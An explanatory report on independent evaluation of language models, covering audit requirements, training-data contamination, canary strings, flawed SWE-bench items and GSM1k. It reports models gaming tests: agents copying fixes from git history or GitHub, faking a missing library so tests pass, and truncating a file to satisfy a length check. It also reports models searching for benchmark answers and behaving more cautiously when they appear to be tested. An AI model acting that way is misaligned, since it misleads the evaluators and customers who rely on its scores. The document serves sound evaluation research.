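# Independent evaluation of language models with test data their developers have not seen

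## What an independent evaluation needs, and how test questions leak

Independent evaluation of a language model is testing by someone other than its developer, the company or group that trained it. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Developers usually publish a table of test scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and insurers base decisions on those scores. Third-party evaluators, outside organizations that design or run tests on a developer's models, give these readers a second source of results.

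Most of these scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring models, made of items (single questions, prompts or tasks), a way to run them, and a grader that decides whether each response passes. For multiple-choice questions, the grader is an answer key. For code, it is a program that runs the model's code and checks the output. For essays or advice, it is a person or, often, a second language model with a marking scheme. A model that passes 670 of 1,000 items scores 67%. The wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the time a model may spend reasoning all affect the score. Nine countries and the European Union have issued joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which asks evaluators to record these settings along with the results.

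*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for outside evaluation, even though developers know their own models better than any outsider and have more staff and computing power to test them. People inside a company tend to share its assumptions and miss the same things. The company also decides whether its model is safe enough to release, while wanting to release it quickly.

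In an early case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and said that none of them had leaked into its training data. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), a later check found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. OpenAI may have acted in good faith but searched for the wrong kind of copy.

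An outside score is not automatically better, though. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes get only days. A hurried evaluator who uses a poorly chosen prompt can underrate the model.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor goes a step beyond the score. It is a third party that uses tests and other evidence to judge whether a specific claim about a model or company is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* is a detailed recent statement of what that takes. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to verify what the leading developers say about safety and security, and to have access to non-public information while they do it. Several of the authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, among them METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the answer. Their requirements are mostly familiar from financial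 auditing and product testing all the same. For the part of an audit that rests on tests, five matter most:

1. The model must not have seen the items. Evaluators try to secure this with a held-out set: items that they keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. They also want test environments that the company cannot observe. By January 2026 the developer Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute had tried out encrypted hardware for this, but only on small systems that were not in production. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has started a programme on similar lines, in which developers volunteer models and the agency runs them on blind data in a sealed-off environment.

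2. The auditor must control the choice of test, the grader and publication. A company that picks the test can pick one its model does well on, and a company that controls publication can sit on a bad result. At present developers mostly grant deeper access under private contracts, and they have a large say in the scope and timing of the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, metrics and pass marks before any results come in.

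3. The auditor must know what it is testing. Most evaluators reach a model through the developer's API, its paid online access point, and see only the answers that come back. Behind the API the developer may update the model halfway through a test, or swap in a weaker version when its servers are busy, without telling anyone. The auditor needs to know the version, the settings and which safeguards are on, and needs some way to check that customers get the same system.

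4. There must be enough items for the score to mean something. The arithmetic comes at the end of this section.

5. The result must bear on the target behaviour, which is the conduct in real use that the auditor wants to know about.

The last of these is the hardest to achieve. Evaluators can't observe a model doing everything its users will ask of it, so they use a proxy task, which stands in for the target behaviour because it is easier to run and score. For example, to find out whether a model gives patients safe advice, they may use multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that people draw from it. A score of 90% on the exam is good evidence that the model knows a lot of medicine, but much weaker evidence that it will tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

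Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check whether the test measures what it claims to measure (construct validity) and whether the test conditions resemble real use (ecological validity). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that once evaluators decide to automate the grading, they tend to favour whatever a machine can grade.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how they behave. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's September 2026 article in Scientific American, describes an experiment at the non-profit lab Transluce in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared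 to work at an AI lab. Newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did, so evaluators have less evidence of this in the transcripts.

How many of these needs an audit can meet depends on access and time. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

- At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with API access and a private set of tests, and takes much of what the company says at face value. Their very loose estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
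- One level up, the auditor works for months, repeats a sample of the company's own tests and interviews staff.
- The third level is a multi-year engagement with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything.
- The highest level would catch deliberate deception such as hidden training runs. In January 2026 the authors thought it infeasible with the tools of the day.

This is a proposal. Krywko reports that, as of September 2026, there was no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

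### How test items reach a model

Proprietary data is any data a developer owns or controls, including its training data, its internal logs and sometimes the questions of a test it paid for. Leaked data is test items that have reached a model's training data. A developer can own a test's questions without training on them, and a model can learn the answers to a test that nobody owns, though people often confuse the two kinds of data. Auditors often need to see proprietary data to do their work, but leaked data spoils their tests. The presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data is usually called contamination.

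The most obvious way for test questions to leak is through web crawls. Developers copy a large part of the public web for training text, including benchmarks that researchers have posted for others to use. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from public code, partly for this reason. Developers do filter their training text, and a common method is to look for runs of words that also occur in a test item. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) mentions a threshold of thirteen units of text in a row.

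Such a filter misses paraphrased copies. People discuss test questions on forums, translate them and turn them into exercises. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such copies are in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They converted 1% of the base training text and all of the later fine-tuning data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two passages have similar meanings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one passage with matching content for 77.5% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for all 257 problems in MBPP, a simpler Python test. They also found word-for-word copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers report results.

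Some of the matches are probably not leaks. Many people have independently written the same beginner's exercise, and the judge's categories included passages that cover only part of a problem. This makes little difference to the score, because the model has trained on the question either way. The matches also don't show that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since outsiders could find them only because its makers published the data.

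Testing a closed model can leak the test, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer then has the questions, though not the answer key, and its policy determines whether they are used in training. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published studies and counted those that had given test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, in a form that OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on. The API was safer at the time. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company learned from conversations on the website but not from API traffic. Evaluators still have to take such statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data, and without that guarantee, a held-out set becomes less secret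 each time it is used.

Some developers may train on a test deliberately, but outsiders can rarely prove it, because training on leaked questions by accident would produce the same score. People even ask whether labs train for a half-serious test by the programmer Simon Willison, who asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI replied, "we do not hill climb on svg art", and his denial is believable because most models still draw the pelican badly.

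Training on some of a benchmark's questions can also raise a model's score on questions it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, with worked answers from a stronger model. Before this training, Olmo 3 scored 66.0%. Afterwards it scored 87.9% on the items it had trained on and 87.3% on the unseen half. Its score on TrueDetective, a different benchmark of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%, so it had learned how to do MuSR without getting better at detective puzzles in general. Keeping half of a benchmark private may therefore not provide a clean check if the other half is published. The effect varies, however. When the same researchers did this with exact copies of MBPP items, the score on the unseen half hardly changed.

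The remaining kind of leak happens during the test, when a model with web access looks up the answer. This inflates the score just as contamination does, though it is not strictly contamination because nothing enters the training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in an older medical benchmark could be found on the web. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on a NIST research blog, Hamin and Edelman cite the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models searching for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

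The problem can also be tiny. CAISI, the NIST centre that runs the blog, found in its own logs that at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench succeeded through this kind of cheating. Evaluators can close this route more easily than the others, by cutting off internet access or by recording and reading every search.

### Canary strings

In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, included a canary string in every task to make filtering easier. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for and use to filter out documents containing it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. Later benchmarks adopted the idea, and many included BIG-bench's string within their own so that existing filters would catch the new tests.

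All of this depends on developers' goodwill. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, a canary does nothing against a developer who wants the benchmark in the training data. It also protects only the documents that contain it, and someone who pastes a question into a forum post will seldom include the canary.

Canary strings have a poor record so far. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reproduced them. Google has confirmed that it does not filter on canaries and uses other methods, which the post's author thinks are weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that they are stronger, because Google searches for the text of the benchmark questions and so catches them with or without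 a marker. The commenter is surely right about stray copies, but a developer can search only for questions it already has, so it would miss any test that its owners keep private. A developer could use both methods, and the commenter would do so.

Reciting a canary also doesn't prove that a model has seen the test items. Bloggers have put the BIG-bench string into posts about evaluation, so a model could have learned it from those. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, has the same problem. Its maintainers attach a 28-character string to each private item and scan everything a tested model writes for that string, or for versions with a few characters changed. However, they also publish the string in their code repository. They reason that if a model recites it although its developer never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. But the repository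 is public, so it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a developer never had access to it. Reciting a second string, used only in the private items, would be better evidence of a leak.

### What leaks and chance do to a score

Suppose a model would get a share *p* of items right if it had seen none of them. A share *c* of the test has leaked, and on those items its accuracy is *m*. Then:

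observed score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*

With *p* = 0.60, *c* = 0.20 and *m* = 0.95, the observed score is 0.48 + 0.19 = 0.67. The inflation is *c*(*m* − *p*), here seven points, so a leak raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. The same leak would add only one point to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 0.90. A leak can also reverse a ranking. A clean model with a true accuracy of 0.64 is better than the one in this example but would rank below it.

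*m* can be well below 1. Olmo 3 scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before the training stage whose data contained half the puzzles, and 32.9% after it. If the leaked puzzles were no harder than the rest, and the rest gained nothing, *m* is only about 0.37. The formula also assumes that a leak helps only on the leaked items, but the MuSR result shows that the benefit can spread to the others, which makes the true inflation larger than *c*(*m* − *p*).

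Chance moves scores as well. A test is a sample of the questions that an evaluator might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. For *n* independent items the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At *p* = 0.60, the standard error is 4.9 points for 100 items and 1.5 points for 1,000. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true figure.

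An outsider hardly ever knows *c* or *m*, but can write new items and compare the model's score on them with its score on the old ones. In the example, the model scores 0.67 on the old test and should score 0.60 on the new one. With 100 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the 7-point gap from chance. With 1,000 items in each, the standard error is 2.1 points, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The gap reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance at about 360 items per set, and an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly 740. These figures assume that the new items are exactly as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange.

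## SWE-bench: a coding test built from public code

For about eighteen months before OpenAI retired it in February 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. It is a subset of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 items from 12 open-source Python projects.

These projects keep their code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short written report. A programmer then proposes a change in a pull request, usually with new tests, and the project closes the issue when it accepts the change. Each SWE-bench item comes from one such closed issue. The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It works as an agent, using a program called a scaffold that lets it open files, run commands and continue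 for many steps.

The model doesn't see the programmer's own fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that act as the grader. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that the model has fixed the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

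The model solves the item only if every test in both sets passes.

This method produces realistic items with little work, since the programmers have already written the problem, a solution and the tests. But they wrote the tests for their own fix and didn't expect anyone to run them on a different one. In one item, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn complains that the software ignores a setting. The hidden test passes only if the code shows a warning with the exact wording the programmers settled on in the pull request, which the model can't see.

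To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 items chosen at random. Three of them rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to fail a correct solution. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another serious problem. About 540 items remained. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take an engineer more than an hour and picked the rest at random to reach 500. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from dropping hard items. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the answers.

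### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items. The company took the 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged.

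The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 items they reviewed (59.4%). In 49, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. In 26, the tests checked for features not described in the issue, and the other 7 had various faults. The auditors reviewed only items that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of all 500 items, but the auditors did not review the other 362.

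Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is the source of one item with an over-strict test, pylint-4551. The tool includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how a piece of software fits together. In the issue behind the item, a user asks for these diagrams to show type hints, the notes in which a programmer states that a variable holds, say, text or a number. There are many ways to write this feature. The programmer who fixed the issue added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. If a model calls its function anything else, Python stops with an import error before running any checks, and the model fails the item even if its diagrams are correct.

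A model can still pass an over-strict test by guessing the required name or remembering it, so the test partly measures memory. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that looked almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

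In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The model therefore failed about 31 items, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have memorized some of the fixes or be good at predicting what a project's programmers would write. Some of the items may also be fairer than the reviewers thought.

### What recall proves

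OpenAI also tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in Verified. GPT-5 had the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details of the item from the other model. It could change its approach after each turn and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much item-specific information the reply contained beyond what was in the prompt, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strong cases, and OpenAI's staff read the examples that the company published.

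All three models had memorized details of some items. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and produced the exact condition the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash received only an item's ID and produced details of the issue and the patch, including the line numbers.

A model is very unlikely to reproduce a code comment word for word by chance, so the models had almost certainly trained on these texts. The recall doesn't show where the texts came from. Django's own repository (the project's stored code and its history) contains the Django fixes, so a developer could have trained a model on them without using the benchmark, with the same effect on the score.

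The size of that effect is much harder to estimate. In the formula from the previous section, a leak inflates a score by *c*(*m* − *p*), the share of items that leaked times the gain in accuracy on those items. The probe gives at best a minimum for *c*, since a model can learn from a fix without being able to recite it, and OpenAI published examples rather than a count. The probe also doesn't measure the gain. The patch that Gemini reproduced replaces a `$` with `\Z` in two places, and a good model would probably have found that without having seen it. Fifteen turns with a questioner that has the answer may also draw out text that a model wouldn't use when simply asked to fix a bug.

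Two later studies tried to measure the benefit. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, shuffling the order of the code and rewriting the parts near the bug, while checking that the software still behaved as before. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming caused most of the drop where they tested it separately. They tested the model that fell by 14.4 points only on the 300 items with the clearest signs of leakage, so the other three models' drops of 6 to 11 points are a better guide to the effect on the whole test.

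Not all of this is inflation, because a model that knows Django well really is better at fixing it, as a person would be, and strange names make code harder for anyone to read. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of strange names by disguising 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. It solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five issues.

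Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired 100 items from Verified with similar bug fixes from the same projects that were not in SWE-bench. They asked models which files needed changing and allowed three guesses. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the Verified items and 61% of the others, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3 to +23 points. The comparison fixes were also public, so the models may have trained on both groups, which would shrink the gap. Together, the two studies suggest that familiarity raises Verified scores by several points, but they don't separate memory of the answers from ordinary knowledge of the projects.

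### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI had released this test five months earlier, and Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, explain how they built it. It has 1,865 items in three splits:

| Split | Items | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the items |
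| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the items to check for overfitting later |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from startups | Scale AI keeps the items and publishes scores |

For the first two splits, Scale AI chose only projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their source code too. It hoped this would deter companies from training on them, but a developer who ignores the licence or doesn't check it can still do so. In the held-out split, only the items are hidden, and the fixes are still in open-source code. Only the commercial split uses code that a web crawler couldn't have collected. OpenAI's probe did find that models recalled less of Pro's public items than of Verified's, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

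The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro and runs every model on it in the same way, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Deng and colleagues report that the best models of the time scored about 23% on Pro, compared with over 70% on Verified. The gap is not clear evidence of memorization, because Pro is also much harder. Its gold patches average 107 lines across four files, and Deng and colleagues left out any fix of fewer than ten lines. In Verified, 161 of the 500 items need only one or two lines. Pro also includes JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and its scores depend heavily on how much detail the instructions include. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% without the extra requirements that people at Scale AI had written for each item. To show contamination, an evaluator would need new items that were as hard as the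 old ones.

Comparisons within Pro have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public split and 17.8% on the commercial one, but the startups' code may simply be harder to work with.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that scores on the public split then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise comes from differences in test settings. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, in runs that Deng and colleagues stopped after 50 turns or $2. At high effort, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in their main results. The 80.3% matches Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic ran with its own scaffold.

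### OpenAI's audit of Pro

In the same post, OpenAI reported an audit of Pro's 731 public items. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 items. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then ran the code and investigated each flagged item several times before a researcher made the final decision. This gave a count of 200 broken items (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers judged each flagged item and counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

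Some tests were too strict, as in Verified. Some instructions left out things the tests required, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an item whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, and the engineers gave this as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did. Neither group looked at the 445 items the filter let through, so the true number of faulty items may be higher.

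OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro five months after making it. It did not name a replacement, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models.

A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 items, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 items the agents found to be broken, or at least 105 of the 249 the engineers found. Weak tests account for some of these passes, and copying may account for others.

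### Solutions copied from the project's history

Programmers use a program called git to record every change to a project. Pro gave agents this record along with the code, and in some items the record ran past the date of the fix, so an agent could look up the fix and copy it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, removed Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for this reason. The Decoder reports that the ranking changed when the firm replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. Its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, mentions that the model's developers changed Pro's official files so that agents couldn't read the answer in the git logs. That is sensible, but it means their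 score is not strictly comparable with scores on the original files.

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and don't contest it. They discarded 89 items and repaired 391, which left 642 in the new version. Where the instructions were at fault, they rewrote them and left the tests unchanged. An engineer who had seen neither the original item nor the gold patch then had to solve the item from the new instructions.

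The researchers also measured how much copying raised a model's score. One leading model fetched solutions from GitHub and copied them word for word on 351 of the items it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of these. The other 114 items amount to about 16 percentage points on the 731-item test. Dan and colleagues cite a similar result from another team, which blocked such leaks and saw 186 of one model's passes become failures, while only 15 failures became passes. These figures are much firmer than any estimate of how much memorization raises scores, because an evaluator can cut off a model's internet access but can't remove what it learned in training.

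In the new version, agents can connect only to the server that runs the model. Some agents couldn't download a software library they needed, so they made a fake one, and their solutions passed the tests. Dan and colleagues now grade each solution in a fresh copy of the project, so fakes left outside the submitted patch no longer work.

Of the 480 items that Scale AI repaired or discarded, 212 had tests that were too weak, or instructions that were incomplete, contradicted the tests or gave away the solution. Those 212 items make up 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, although the two companies used different definitions and many of Scale AI's edits were small clarifications. Scale AI's total is higher mainly because it includes another 223 items whose repairs changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary.

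The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the repaired items, and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. Errors in the test clearly caused many of the old failures. For example, no model had solved an item whose hidden test required the name "Sample" where the instructions implied "Sample.app", but every system that Dan and colleagues checked solved it once the instructions mentioned the difference. The test is now saturated, and even the 51 hardest items don't separate the top four systems. The fixes are also older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions don't address memorisation.

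### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and it decided which tests to audit and when to publish. In February it audited only items that its own model had trouble with. An auditor who looks only at failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too weak, so the corrections will tend to raise scores. By July OpenAI also had a reason to dislike Pro, because Codex had done badly on it in the Artificial Analysis index.

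Even so, OpenAI was probably right about the flaws in both tests. Anyone can look at the public items and see, for example, the import in pylint-4551. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent, built on an Anthropic model, that flagged the same item without access to OpenAI's post. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro before OpenAI published its audit, and Scale AI rewrote much of the test even though it was its own and it had reason to defend it. The February audit also embarrassed OpenAI, whose own reviewers had approved those 82 items in 2024. The larger gap is that OpenAI didn't examine in February whether the models' passes were legitimate.

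### Automated audits and their mistakes

Using six engineers per item is expensive, so researchers have started to use models for this work. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the instructions, software environment and grader for 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major problems in 25.7% of the items. The rate for coding was among the lowest, at 14.1%. Safety had the highest rate, at 42.2%, and safety benchmarks often use language models as graders.

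People who checked 56 of the major problems fully agreed with 73% of them and at least partly agreed with 91%. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, an earlier Claude model found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. The method therefore raises some false alarms and misses perhaps a third of real faults. It is accurate enough for choosing which items to check by hand, but the 25.7% is only a rough estimate.

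When Wang and colleagues removed the items with problems, average scores on Verified rose by 9.9%. This corrected failures that the models didn't deserve, but not any undeserved passes on the remaining items. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for those passes. For each passing solution, an agent compared the code with the instructions and wrote new tests for anything that seemed to be missing. It kept a test only if the gold patch passed it, and a second agent checked that the instructions required the behavior being tested. Of 4,487 passing solutions on five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, 34.4% failed at least one new test, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

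In one case, a model that had to make a compressed file smaller cut a piece off the end. The official test checked only the file's length, so the model passed with a corrupt file. That task came from DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis had chosen to replace Pro. However, the 34.4% is a strict count, because a solution fails if it misses a single requirement, including rare cases where a human reviewer might accept the miss.

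Faults like these tend to surface late. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes flaws in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, that became apparent only once agents were good enough to find shortcuts or to produce correct answers that the grader rejected. A review at launch, even one as careful as OpenAI's in 2024, can't catch them all. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the build-up of such faults "benchmark maintenance debt". They want maintainers to keep running automated checks for faults for as long as people use a benchmark, and to have a person approve each repair.

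Audits of benchmarks can also contain errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own automated audit of five safety benchmarks, in which they had altered the items to see whether scores changed only when they should. For two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the model because the scoring program built its own prompt and ignored the change. An unchanged score then looked like evidence that the benchmark was robust. In another run, the program that extracted the model's answers could read only 44% of the replies and marked the rest wrong.

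While fixing the first fault, Li and colleagues introduced another that set some of the measured effects to exactly zero. They noticed it only when they looked at the raw output for each model and benchmark. Their case study is small and covers only two small models, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But none of the errors was visible in the summary figures, so anyone who relies on an automated audit should also ask for the raw output.

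## GSM1k and its successors: replacing a leaked test with new questions

None of the SWE-bench studies had new items that matched the old ones in difficulty. Researchers have come closer with school mathematics, where new questions are easy to write and check. They started from GSM8K, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021 with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year.

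By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, and its questions had been public for three years. The test is now of little use for evaluating leading models, but it is still the best-studied case of a leaked test and its replacements. Researchers have paid people to write new problems, changed the names and numbers in the old ones, and had language models write problems from a description.

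### A copy written by people

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 human-written problems that Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. The researchers asked for problems with each number of steps in the same proportion as in GSM8K.

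The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved them without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded every problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's, which left 1,419. A quality audit cut the number to 1,375. The remaining answers were slightly larger than GSM8K's, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the two sets' answers similar in size.

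They also ran three checks on the match:

- 19 people looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to find the odd one out. They were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both sets.

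These checks are reassuring but not very sensitive. The timed test included only 14 people, so it could easily miss a 10% difference in difficulty, and the two old models are so weak at mathematics that their scores had little room to drop.

The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the models that dropped could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of them.

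Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed GSM8K questions from the training data of its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, the absence of a drop doesn't show that a developer kept GSM8K out of its training data.

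Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins scored 95% on it. It also set aside a small number of questions that it has not yet given to any model, in case the others leaked while it was testing models through their developers' APIs.

### Chance, difficulty or a leak

One of the largest drops was that of Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k. Applying the standard-error formula to each set and combining the results gives:

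standard error of the drop = √(0.437 × 0.563/1,319 + 0.357 × 0.643/1,205) = 0.019

The drop of 8.0 points is about four times the standard error of 1.9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Gemma-7b fell 4.3 points, from 51.9% to 47.6%. That is 2.2 standard errors, and about one clean model in 65 would drop that far by chance. One such result means little in a study of many models, but a similar drop in nearly every model of a family is much better evidence.

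GSM1k might also just be harder, in which case clean models would drop too. Suppose that a clean model with scores close to Yi's had lost 3 points. Only 5 of Yi's 8 points would then need another explanation. Each model's drop has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between the two drops has one of about 2.7, and 5 points is only 1.8 times that. The case against Yi would be much weaker. (The true standard error is probably a little smaller, because both models answer the same questions.)

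The clean model used for comparison must have a score similar to that of the suspect model. A model that gets 95% on one test will lose little on a slightly harder one, so the steady scores of GPT-4 and Claude don't show whether GSM1k is harder for a model like Yi. A better comparison is Llemma, an open mathematics model whose developers published its training data and found only a handful of GSM8K problems in it. Llemma's score hardly dropped, which suggests that GSM1k is not much harder and that most of Yi's drop was not caused by harder questions.

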